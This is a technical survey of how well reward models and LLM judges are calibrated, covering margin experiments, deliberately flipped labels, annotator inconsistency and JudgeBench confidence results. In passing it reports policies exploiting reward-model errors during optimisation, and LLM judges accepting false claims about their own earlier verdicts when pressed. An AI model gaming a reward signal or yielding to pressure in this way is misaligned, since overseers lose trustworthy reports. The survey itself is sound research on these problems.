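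This is good evidence for collecting comparisons with clear winners. It is weaker evidence for required margins, because the evenly spaced scores changed the labels. Annotators in that condition were more decisive about close pairs, so each label carried more information. A required margin changes only the loss. It may still improve accuracy, as some of the experiments above suggest, but this argument doesn't explain why.

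Accuracy also depends on which responses the annotators compared. Pukdee and colleagues use "connectivity" to describe how tightly the training comparisons constrain the score differences that matter at test time. In Zhu and colleagues' example, connectivity is low because a single comparison links the third response to the rest. Wide true margins can also lower connectivity. When Pukdee and colleagues multiplied all the true scores by a larger constant, connectivity fell, probably because nearly all the winners then came from a few top responses.

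To test this outside simulations, they trained a linear layer on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets. They tested every version on the same UltraFeedback pairs, with labels from a strong reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
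| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The model with the narrowest margins came second in accuracy, ahead of two models with wider margins. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to its high connectivity, since the two weaker datasets concentrate on safety and cover fewer of the general requests in the test. All four average margins are large, since the logistic formula turns even 8.8 into a confidence above 0.999. These averages don't establish a calibration error, because an average can be high even when many margins are narrow. But between 18% and 26% of the verdicts were wrong, and the researchers had trained only a single linear layer of the model.

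## Reward models checked against human choices, from Anthropic's 2022 study onward

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared the score margins of Anthropic's reward models with crowdworkers' choices. Without any recalibration, the margins were about right or slightly too narrow, so reward models are not always overconfident.

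The crowdworkers chatted with large language models and saw two responses at each turn. Some asked for help and chose the more helpful response. Others tried to provoke harmful output and chose the more harmful response, which Bai and colleagues counted as the worse one. The dataset contained about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For the calibration test, Bai and colleagues held back 35% of the data instead of their usual 5%, for better statistics.

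In Anthropic's 2022 study, researchers measured how often crowdworkers had chosen the response that the reward model scored higher, at each margin between the two scores. If a model is calibrated, crowdworkers should agree with it 90% of the time when the margin is 2.2. A model trained and tested only on helpfulness data matched the expected agreement rates very closely. Crowdworkers agreed with a model trained and tested on a mixture of helpful and harmless data slightly more often than its margins implied.

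This test compares the reward model with one crowdworker's choice, so the result measures how likely one annotator is to agree with the model. It is much weaker evidence of whether the preferred response was correct. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of labels. Bai and colleagues did not expect the crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that the crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

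In a second test, researchers decided in advance which answer in each pair was better. The reward models got 86% of the pairs right, but they were confidently wrong on three. In all three, the better response was an admission of ignorance and the worse one was a polished answer with mistakes. The worst error was a strong preference for an explanation of US presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors. Crowdworkers might well have made the same choice, but unfamiliar input may also have contributed, because a researcher had written that explanation by hand and the reward models had trained only on text from language models.

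### Why these models were not overconfident

This is most likely because Bai and colleagues typically made only one pass through the data, so the models could not benefit from memorising individual labels. The models had also been through an earlier round of preference training before they saw the human comparisons, though how this would affect confidence is less clear.

The slight underconfidence on mixed data could have the same cause. A model trained on only one of the two kinds of data did much worse than chance on the other, because a refusal is often the better response to a harmful request but the worse response to an ordinary one. Learning when to refuse and when to help probably takes longer, and a single training pass may have ended before the margins grew wide enough. Testing this guess would require training the same model for different lengths of time.

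Crowdworkers also recorded how strongly they preferred a response, and Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison with the weakest rating from both the training and the test data. Dropping these doesn't make a model calibrated, but it left the model's confidence on close calls untested. A model that learned only from clearer preferences may well be overconfident on such pairs, because where one worker barely prefers A, the next could easily prefer B.

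### What reinforcement learning could rely on

Calibration mattered to Anthropic because it planned to use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. If the scores are calibrated, a gain in reward corresponds to an increase in how often people prefer the new model. Bai and colleagues treat scores, win rates and Elo ratings as interchangeable. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same logistic formula as the reward scores but on a different scale, where one point of reward equals about 174 Elo points.

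They say this inference holds only if the data resembles the training data, with users similar to the crowdworkers, and the scores lie within the range covered by the calibration test. Reinforcement learning makes both conditions harder to meet because it searches for responses that score higher than those the reward model learned from.

Bai and colleagues tested when reward model scores stop being reliable by training separate reward models on two halves of their data. They then optimised a language model against one reward model and scored its responses with the other. The two agreed well up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher average scores than the independent one, so some of the apparent improvement came from exploiting errors specific to the first reward model. This experiment would not reveal errors common to both, which probably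 existed because the same crowdworkers labelled both halves.

Accuracy also fell when both responses in a pair had high scores. Some of this drop is expected, since two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. But good responses were also rare in the data, and telling them apart may take more ability than the reward model has. Anthropic responded by collecting new comparisons from its improved models and retraining the reward models roughly once a week.

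### Reward models checked against an answer key

Later tests mostly compare reward models with benchmark labels. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, used RewardBench 2, in which each prompt comes with four responses and a label that marks one as correct. They converted the four scores into probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. The probability that a response is the best is its strength divided by the sum of all four strengths. (Their appendix puts the raw reward in this formula. This is presumably shorthand for e raised to the reward, since raw scores can be negative.)

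The evaluation covered all the Bradley–Terry reward models on the public leaderboard, but the plot shows calibration error for only the ten best-calibrated ones. It therefore shows how well calibrated the best reward models are on this benchmark, and a developer who picks a model from the rest of the leaderboard should expect worse calibration.

They also compute the error in a way that makes it look smaller, by pooling the probabilities of all four responses to each prompt, including the three that the model didn't pick. Suppose a reward model always gives its top-ranked response a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, and the top-ranked response is correct 75% of the time. The gap between probability and accuracy is 0.22 for that response. Each of the others is correct about 8.3% of the time, which is a gap of 0.073. The average over all four is 0.11, half the error for the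 top-ranked response, which is the one a developer would act on. The pooled figure is a valid measure of error across all four probabilities, but it can't be compared directly with errors from pairwise tests.

Thies and colleagues found that better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was imperfect. They suggest that calibration captures a dimension of quality beyond accuracy. But much of the correlation could arise because the models have similarly high confidence. If several reward models all have confidence near 0.99, each one's calibration error is roughly 0.99 minus its accuracy, so ranking them by calibration is the same as ranking them by accuracy. The models that break the pattern are more interesting because their confidence must differ from that of the others.

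The link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues think this could be because one small error can make a mathematical answer completely wrong, whereas safety and relevance are matters of degree. That would fit with how reward models are trained. They learn from recorded preferences, so a model could predict human choices perfectly and still look miscalibrated on questions where people tend to choose the wrong answer.

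### Low error after recalibration

Other researchers have assumed that the raw probabilities of open reward models are unreliable and corrected them before use. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used histogram binning. They sorted half of the pairs in a preference dataset by the reward model's probability and divided them into 30 equal bins of more than 1,200 pairs each. They then replaced each probability with the share of pairs in its bin in which the first response was preferred. On the other half of the data, the corrected probabilities matched the labels more closely than the raw ones, both for a reward model tested on PKU-SafeRLHF and for one tested on a Skywork dataset.

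Liu and colleagues wanted these probabilities to estimate how the whole population would choose, so they could calculate how many labels a company must inspect to catch a careless annotator. On PKU-SafeRLHF, most corrected probabilities were near 0.5, which they took to mean that most choices were close calls. But the labels in a bin would also split evenly if people had clear preferences that the reward model failed to predict. On the Skywork data, most probabilities were far from 0.5. However, the same developer released both the dataset and the reward model, which was probably trained on these pairs. If so, its margins may partly reflect memorised labels, and holding back half the data for the correction would not reveal this.

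WildReward has one of the lowest published errors. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained it on 186,000 responses from real conversations, without pairwise comparisons. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b graded how satisfied each user seemed in their next message, on a scale from 1 to 4, and WildReward learned to predict that grade.

For the calibration test they used the middle difficulty level of RM-Bench, where the benchmark's labels say which of two responses is better. They fitted Platt scaling on half of the pairs and measured the error on the other half. WildReward's ECE was 2.76%, against 8.81% for ArmoRM, an older reward model. Some such correction was necessary, because WildReward's margins are not log-odds. About half of the pairs had a margin above 0.2, and WildReward was right on 87% of them, although the logistic formula turns a margin of 0.2 into a confidence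 of only 0.55. (Peng and colleagues describe the margin as the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, but they must have used its absolute size here, since otherwise accuracy above the threshold would be 100%.)

An ECE of 2.76% does not by itself show that WildReward's margins are informative. The model is right on about 78% of these pairs, so even with uninformative margins, Platt scaling could bring the ECE close to zero by assigning every verdict a confidence of 0.78. But accuracy is 87% above the threshold, which implies just under 70% below it, so the margins do help to separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

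The low error is also weak evidence of calibration on new data. When researchers split a benchmark at random, both halves have the same sources of prompts, kinds of responses and labelling rules, so a correction fitted on one half will almost certainly suit the other. WildReward's larger version is right on 78.4% of the pairs in this benchmark, but on only 62.5% in a collection of human preferences called PPE. If its average confidence stayed at 78% on PPE, its calibration error would be at least 15 percentage points. On RewardBench, where its accuracy is 86.0%, the same average confidence would be too low. The margins might shrink on harder pairs, which would lower the model's confidence and remove some of the error, but only a test on data from another source can show how much.

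Peng and colleagues also tested whether scores are comparable between prompts, using 948 responses labelled as well or badly received by users. WildReward separated the two groups considerably better than reward models trained on pairs. Ordinary pairwise training does little to put different prompts on the same scale, because only the score differences within a prompt affect the loss. But the comparison also favoured WildReward, because the labels were gpt-oss-120b's judgements of the users' replies, and WildReward had been trained to predict labels produced in much the same way.

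### A bias that averages out

A reward model can have a low error on new data overall but large errors for particular kinds of response. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM* (unrelated to the ChARM method for role-playing dialogue), found that reward models over-value the outputs of certain language models. They compared reward models with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between responses from two anonymous models. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which give an expected win rate for any two models. These win rates serve as the truth in the comparison and combine the opinions of many voters, but they apply to a pair of models overall, not to any single pair of responses.

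The clearest case was a version of Google's small Gemma 2 model tuned with SimPO, a method that trains a language model directly on preferences. Its rating was 57 points below that of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which implies that voters would prefer it about 42% of the time. A popular Skywork reward model gave it an average win probability of about 79%, 37 percentage points too high. Three of the other four reward models tested were too high by about 30 points or more, and the fifth was off by about 9.

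The same Skywork model was within 5 points of the expected win rate when it compared GPT-4o-mini with two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. For the small Gemma model without SimPO, it was off by at most 16 points. The language models that reward models over-valued had generally been preference-tuned, which may have taught them the style that reward models favour. When Zhu, Tan and colleagues had the Skywork model choose between responses from the tuned Gemma model and GPT-4o-mini, emojis appeared more than twice as often in the responses it chose as in those it rejected. The bias was worst on factual questions and mildest on mathematics.

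An average calibration figure can miss this completely. Suppose a reward model has a confidence of 0.79 on each of 1,000 pairs, and in 100 of them the higher-scoring response comes from the over-valued model. These figures are invented, apart from the 0.79 and the 42%:

| Source of the higher-scoring response | Pairs | Confidence | How often people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-valued model | 100 | 0.79 | 42% |
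| Other models | 900 | 0.79 | 83% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 0.79 | 79% |

The ECE is zero because it groups pairs only by confidence. Recalibrating with Platt scaling or histogram binning can't help, because all 1,000 pairs have the same margin and their confidence is already correct on average. The error shows up only when the pairs are also grouped by which model wrote the response.

This error becomes harmful when a developer optimises against the reward model. Training would push a language model towards the style of the over-valued model, until most of its responses belonged in the first row of the table. The reward model would then predict that people prefer these responses 79% of the time, when they actually prefer the alternative. Bai and colleagues' first condition rules out this situation, but a calibration test on the original mix of responses would not detect it.

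To correct the bias, Zhu, Tan and colleagues add a constant to the score of every response from the over-valued model, chosen so that the model's average win probability matches the one implied by the Elo ratings. They use the adjusted scores to relabel pairs of responses from the two language models and fine-tune the reward model on the new labels. This brought the Skywork reward model's average probability to within 2 percentage points of the expected 42% and raised its accuracy on RM-Bench from 69.9% to 71.5%. Fine-tuning on 55,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena worked much worse, leaving the average probability at about 69% and reducing accuracy to 60.4%. Zhu, Tan and colleagues attribute this to the votes containing too few comparisons with the over-valued model.

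## Reward models trained on deliberately flipped labels

Researchers can add a known amount of noise to a preference dataset by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a random share of its pairs, then compare a reward model trained on the altered labels with one trained on the originals. In these experiments, random flips shrink the margins well before they reduce accuracy much, which suggests that the models mostly average over the noise rather than memorise it.

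Shen and colleagues (2024) seem to have run the first systematic test of how flipped labels affect reward models. They used four public datasets and four base models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy changed little until the flip rate reached 30–40%. Earlier in 2024, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* had flipped labels to correct pairs that looked mislabelled.

With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. These percentages understate the loss, because random guessing is right half the time. If peak accuracy is 70%, guessing keeps 71% of it. A model that keeps 90% of that peak is right on 63% of pairs, so it has lost 7 of its 20 percentage points above chance.

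Accuracy still holds up surprisingly well, and part of the reason is that large datasets contain more labels than the model needs. Random flips at rate e shrink every preference rate's distance from 0.5 by a factor of 1 − 2e, while the sampling error stays about the same. The model therefore needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to detect the same pattern. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 161,000 training pairs, that gives:

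| Flip rate | Labels needed, relative to no flips | Clean labels that 161,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 103,000 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 58,000 |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 26,000 |
| 40% | 25 times | 6,000 |

With 30% of its labels flipped, a dataset is worth as much as a clean one 16% of its size. Shen and colleagues found that 10–25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95% of full accuracy, depending on the model, so a small loss at 30% and a steep one after 40% is about what one would expect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that its predicted trend persisted with 33.6% of 300,000 labels altered, and similarly suggests that noisy labels need more samples to average out. But spare data can't be the whole explanation, because models needed at least half of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF to reach the same level, yet three of the four kept more of their accuracy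 on it than on HH-RLHF when labels were flipped.

### Lower calibration error without a better grader

As the flip rate rose, the reward models' probabilities moved towards 0.5. Shen and colleagues conclude that noise makes the models less certain but doesn't reverse their preferences. The probabilities fell fastest for HH-RLHF and the Chatbot Arena votes. Shen and colleagues suggest that the HH-RLHF labels may have been noisier to begin with. The responses within each HH-RLHF pair are also unusually similar, so many may be close in quality.

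The flips also seemed to improve calibration. For a model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the ECE from 0.183 to 0.086. Since flips pull confidence down, the original model was probably overconfident. The invented figures below show how a grader's ECE could halve even as the grader gets worse. Each grader's confidence is constant across all pairs.

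| Grader | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.93 | 75% | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| 30% flips | 0.64 | 72% | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Original labels, margins divided by 2.35 | 0.75 | 75% | 0 | 0.56 |
| 50% flips | 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |

The grader trained with 30% of labels flipped has a smaller calibration error than the original, but it is underconfident. Dividing the original grader's margins by a constant removes the calibration error without reducing accuracy. The bottom row shows the extreme case, where half the labels are flipped at random and so contain no information. A grader that gives 0.50 to everything then has an ECE of zero, as Shen and colleagues point out.

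### How many flips halve the margin

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the margins directly. Wu trained two reward models on HH-RLHF with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the labels flipped. The models were DeBERTa-v3-base, a text encoder with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, a generative model with 2 billion. Each trained for one epoch, with five random seeds for DeBERTa and three for Gemma. All runs used the same test set of 8,552 pairs with unflipped labels.

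The mean margin between the chosen and rejected responses halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy fell much more slowly:

| Flip rate | Drop in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, which determines the response the model chooses. DeBERTa trained on 10% flipped labels chose a different response from the clean model on 11.3% of test pairs, yet its accuracy was only 0.9 points lower. About 6.1% of all verdicts therefore went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some verdicts would presumably change whenever the model is retrained, even on the same labels.

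Averaging over the flips explains DeBERTa's result better than Gemma's. A model that learned the recorded preference rates exactly would lose half its margin by a flip rate of 25% at the latest. On a pair where nine people in ten agree, it would do so by about 19%. Gemma kept more than half of its margin past 25%, so averaging alone can't explain its result. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise, but the two models also differed in design and learning rate, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of size.

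These flip rates add to the noise already in HH-RLHF, which Wu estimates at 10–15%. If 15% of the labels are already wrong, flipping 16.3% of all labels at random brings the total to about 26%, because some flips correct labels that were wrong.

Flipping labels also changed how scores related to response length. The ordinary correlation between the two was 0.16 for the model trained on clean labels, 0.29 at 30% flips, and 0.15 at 50%. The rank correlation, which only considers order, was 0.39 at 50%. Wu's main text compares the 0.16 with the 0.39, which mixes the two measures. A model can't learn to prefer long answers from labels flipped half the time, so the ordering by length probably comes from the pretrained network, whose internal state varies with length.

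### Flips on close pairs and clear ones

Human labeling mistakes, unlike random flips, are probably more likely on some pairs than others. Wu therefore also flipped 30% of the labels selectively, choosing either the pairs with the widest margins or those with the narrowest. Flipping the narrow pairs almost eliminated the margins of both reward models, while flipping the wide ones left them largely intact. DeBERTa's preferences differed from the clean model's on 40% of test pairs after the narrow flips, 23% after the wide flips, and 44% when half of all labels were flipped at random.

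This result is hard to explain. Suppose 95% of people prefer the same response in a clear pair and 55% do in a close one. Reversing every label changes the recorded rate from 95% to 5% for the clear pair, but only from 55% to 45% for the close one, so flipping clear pairs should do more damage. Wu argues that close pairs contribute more to what the model learns. That is true when labels are correct, because the gradient shrinks as the margin between the two scores widens. But a wrong label on a clear pair produces a larger gradient than any label on a close one.

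The result may depend on how the pairs were sorted, and Wu does not specify which model supplied the margins or whether they were signed. If they were signed, the lowest margins would belong to pairs where the model disagreed with the label, and reversing those labels can help. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that a model disagreed with, then trained a language model with DPO on each version. The win rate over the starting model was 51.0% with the original labels and 55.7% with the reversed ones. The claim that close pairs matter most is somewhat uncertain until someone repeats Wu's experiment.

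Other studies also use non-uniform flips. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) simulates noise by flipping a pair's label more often when a reward model gives its two responses similar scores. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance of a flip also depends on the pair, and the accuracy of DPO and SimPO fell quickly as flips increased. DPO and SimPO don't use a separate reward model, so the robustness that Shen and colleagues found may not carry over to them.

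### Where wrong labels come from

Some direct evidence suggests that people are less consistent when two answers are close in quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

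A simple model converts these agreement rates into error rates. It assumes that each person has a fixed preference and independently reports the wrong one with probability ε each time, so two reports agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Agreement of 68% implies an ε of 20%, and the rates for the two groups imply about 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. The model ignores ties and real changes of mind. With only 46 and 29 comparisons in the two groups, the difference between them could be due to chance.

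Wu tested whether annotators notice when a response they rejected is presented as their choice. Fifty people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and explained some of their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed only the response they had rejected and labeled it as the one they had selected. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 never reported one.

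The 91% suggests that asking annotators to review or explain a recorded choice would catch few errors. It is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because Wu made the swaps after the participants had chosen. Participants had not necessarily forgotten their choices. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the explanation described the response they had originally picked, while in 21% it described the one on the screen. Most of the rest were too vague to match to either. A trial counted as detected only if the participant explicitly mentioned a mix-up, so those who noticed and said nothing counted as fooled.

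*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research to argue that annotators often have no settled preference to report. They answer because the task requires it, or form a view on the spot from whatever stands out. This matters most for questions about values, such as how harmful a response is. In an analysis of two datasets, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random flips would mostly cancel out in a majority vote, so a shift this large suggests that inconsistent annotators lean in a particular direction, a bias that training a reward model on more labels would not remove.

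Using LLM judges as annotators doesn't remove the problem. Wu had fifteen language models from 2024 and 2025 choose between two responses, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost never accepted this, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. The models could check the claim against their earlier reasoning, which they could still see. When Wu had them first answer with only a letter, four of the fifteen became significantly more likely to accept the false claim, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When the experimenter applied pressure by saying the other response was much better and asking the models to reconsider, the median acceptance rate was 91.4%.

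### Rising scores from a grader that has learned nothing

Wu used a best-of-N test to measure how flipped labels affect a reward model's usefulness. A small Gemma model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. The clean reward model then scored the selected responses. With clean labels, selection raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose and was effectively zero at 50%. Yet every reward model, including the one trained on 50% flips, gave its own selections higher scores as N increased.

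Those rising scores were inevitable. The highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32, whatever the scores measure. If a reward model's scores follow a normal distribution, the expected maximum depends only on N and the standard deviation:

| N | Expected highest score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 2.3 |

Scores from a random number generator would show the same rise. How much the responses improve depends on the correlation ρ between score and quality. If both are normally distributed, picking the highest-scoring of 64 responses raises quality by about 2.3ρ standard deviations. That is 1.2 standard deviations for a correlation of 0.5, and nothing for a correlation of zero. The grader's scores rise by 2.3 standard deviations in both cases, so a developer who watches only those scores can't tell the two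 apart. Scores can also rise without a matching improvement in quality during reinforcement learning.

The same arithmetic guaranteed the clean model's gain of 0.335 if one trained copy both picked and scored the responses. If the picking and scoring were done by copies with different random seeds, the gain shows that two models trained on the same labels agree with each other. No people judged the selected responses, so the test measures how far noisy graders differ from a clean one, which may have faults of its own.

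*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* reports human judgements for a related case, in which a small Qwen model was trained with ordinary DPO on HH-RLHF data with 40% of the labels flipped. Three annotators judged 100 test samples, and the trained model beat its starting point in 62.6% of comparisons. A version of DPO that corrects for the noise won 67.6%. Training on very noisy labels can therefore still move a language model towards outputs that people prefer.

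### Noise in graded preferences

When annotators record how strongly they prefer a response, labels can be wrong by different amounts. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, whose labels run from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better). Their method learns thresholds that divide the possible margins into seven bands, one for each label.

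The experiment used two kinds of noise. The first moved a label up or down one level with equal probability, and the second replaced the label with a level drawn at random from all seven. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, where the model trained on the original labels scored 0.843.

| Share of labels altered | Moved by one level | Redrawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
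| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

Afsharrad and colleagues credit the learned thresholds for the steady results in the middle column. A simpler explanation is that moving a label by one level never reverses a preference. A +1 becomes 0 or +2, so no label favours the wrong response even when all of them are altered.

The results in the right-hand column are also less impressive than they look, because a redrawn label reverses direction only three times in seven and keeps it just as often. Redrawing a share of the labels therefore weakens their direction about as much as flipping half that share. The 0.757 in the second row corresponds to 25% flips. The 0.722 in the third corresponds to 37.5%, roughly where Shen and colleagues found that accuracy begins to fall.

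The same study compared the method with ordinary Bradley–Terry training on clean labels. On RewardBench, the ordinary model made 433 errors with an average margin of 3.8, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.98 under the logistic formula. The model trained with the new method made 282 errors with an average margin of 0.5. The drop in errors is a clear improvement, but the smaller margins are harder to interpret because the training penalises large thresholds, which probably narrows the margins of correct verdicts too, and the comparison covers only the errors.

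### When a developer could notice

A narrower margin can reveal that training labels have become less consistent while accuracy still looks normal. In Wu's results for DeBERTa with 10% of labels flipped, accuracy fell by 0.9 points, and the average margin fell by 0.36 times the standard deviation of the changes across pairs. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, the fall in margin would be about 11 standard errors, while the drop in accuracy would be smaller than its standard error of about 1.1 points and so too small to distinguish from chance.

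A developer can't interpret a mean margin of 0.8 without a reference, because the margin's size depends on the model and the length of training. Wu's experiment compared it with the margin of a model of the same design trained on clean labels. Developers rarely have labels they know to be clean, but those who retrain regularly could use an earlier batch of labels that they trust. They would need to keep the model, the training recipe and the test pairs fixed, and train several copies on each batch to see how much the margin varies by chance.

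The method also requires the model to average over wrong labels instead of memorising them, so it is safest to compare margins after the first pass through the data.

Even a reliable fall in the margin could mean either that annotators have become careless or that language models have improved and the responses being compared have become more alike, so that careful people disagree more often. To tell which, a developer could ask the same annotators to label a few hundred of the new pairs again several days later, and ask other people to label them too. If individuals contradict their own earlier choices, the labels are noisy. If they repeat those choices but disagree with each other, the narrower margin reflects a real difference of opinion.

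## How often LLM judges are right when they are sure

When an LLM judge's reported confidence in a verdict is above 90%, the verdict may be right nine times in ten or one time in five, depending on the model. Tian and colleagues found both rates among the 14 models from 2024 and 2025 that they tested on JudgeBench, a benchmark of 350 pairs of answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is objectively correct and the other has a subtle error, so the benchmark measures whether verdicts are correct rather than whether they match most people's preferences.

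Each judge stated its confidence as a percentage. In separate runs, Tian and colleagues also measured confidence from ten samples and, for eight of the models, from token probabilities. The table shows accuracy in the first run and the ECE for each measure of confidence, in percentage points.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated percentage | ECE, ten samples | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
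| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8 | 13.0 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 |

Stated percentages had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than ten samples for nine of the 14 models, even though sampling runs the judge ten times. GPT-4.1's samples almost always gave the same verdict. Its accuracy was 63.1% with either method, so its sampling ECE of 34.9 implies an average confidence of about 98%. This is probably partly because the prompt has the judge name the winner before explaining the choice. A model without built-in reasoning therefore answers before it has reasoned, and tends to give the same answer every time. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers and can reason differently in each run. Its ten samples gave better calibrated confidence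 than its stated percentage, and taking the majority verdict raised its accuracy to 85.4%.

An ECE doesn't show whether a judge is at least more reliable when it is sure. Tian and colleagues also report how often some of the judges were right when their stated confidence was above 90%, and accuracy on the remaining pairs follows by subtraction. (The group technically includes any verdicts with confidence below 10%, but there are presumably few of those.)

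| Judge | Pairs with confidence above 90% | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38% | 83% | 51% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 59% | 71% | 43% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 54% | 33% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 89% | 20% | 26% |

GPT-4.1's confidence percentages are too high but still useful, since its accuracy is more than 30 points higher when it is sure. Mistral-Nemo is sure nearly all the time, and its confidence doesn't help identify its correct verdicts. The best judge gave more than 90% confidence on 69% of pairs and was right on 91% of those pairs. Two of the published tables disagree about whether this judge was DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-235B.

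### Accuracy below a coin flip

Six of the 14 judges were right on fewer than half of the pairs, although random guessing between two answers should give 50%. If Mistral-Nemo really chose the wrong answer four times in five, reversing its verdicts would give 80% accuracy.

The scoring method is a more likely explanation. Judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so evaluators often present each pair in both orders and count the pair as correct only if the judge picks the right answer both times. Random guessing then scores 25%, and a judge that always picks the first answer scores zero. Under this scoring, Mistral-Nemo's 20% and GPT-4.1-nano's 27% would both be close to chance. This is a guess, because Tian and colleagues don't say whether they scored pairs this way.

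A both-orders rule would exaggerate overconfidence, because a judge attaches its confidence to a single verdict while the rule requires two correct verdicts. If a share a of pairs pass, each remaining pair could still contain one correct verdict, so accuracy per verdict could be as high as (1 + a)/2. For GPT-4o that is 75%, compared with the reported 50%. GPT-4o's average confidence was at most 89%, since the gap between average confidence and reported accuracy can't exceed the ECE of 39 points. The rule could therefore explain up to 25 of those 39 points, up to 40 of Mistral-Nemo's 74, and almost all of Qwen3-235B's calibration error.

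Radharapu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge on JudgeBench, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 14.5 points, against 47.4 for Llama-3.3-70B in the other study. A judge with 42% accuracy could have an ECE of 14.5 only if its average confidence were below 57%, which would be unusually low for a stated percentage, so their judge was probably right much more than 42% of the time. But they used a larger set of JudgeBench pairs and had the judge reason and express its doubts before giving a verdict, so the scoring rule isn't the only possible cause of the difference.

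Tian and colleagues also tried to improve the judges by giving one model the verdicts, confidence scores and explanations of several others and having it make the final decision. With Qwen3-235B in that role, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 86.3% and the ECE fell from 11.8 to 6.4. Simple majority voting reached 80.0% accuracy and an ECE of 10.8. Calibration seems to have improved because the verdicts got better rather than because the stated confidence got lower, since accuracy rose by more than the ECE fell. The gains depended on which model made the final decision. GPT-4o's accuracy didn't change, and DeepSeek-R1's fell by eight points.

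### A score that rewards confident judges

Tian and colleagues argue that ECE neglects the verdicts that matter most in practice, the very confident ones that a developer would accept automatically. They propose a new measure, the TH-Score:

TH-Score = (e^(a − 0.5) − 1) × c

Here a is the accuracy on verdicts whose confidence is within a set distance of 0% or 100% (10 points in the main experiments), and c is the percentage of all verdicts in that group. For GPT-4.1, a is 0.835 and c is 38.0, so the score is (e^0.335 − 1) × 38.0 = 15.1. The published value is 7.55, half of that. Other published values are also about half of what the formula gives, so the formula is probably missing a factor of one half.

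The aim is reasonable, but the score doesn't measure calibration, because the formula doesn't compare confidence with accuracy. A judge that reports 95% confidence on every pair and is right on 75% of them would score 28.4, nearly twice as much as GPT-4.1. It would score that high because it is confident about everything, even though it is overconfident by 20 points and its confidence doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

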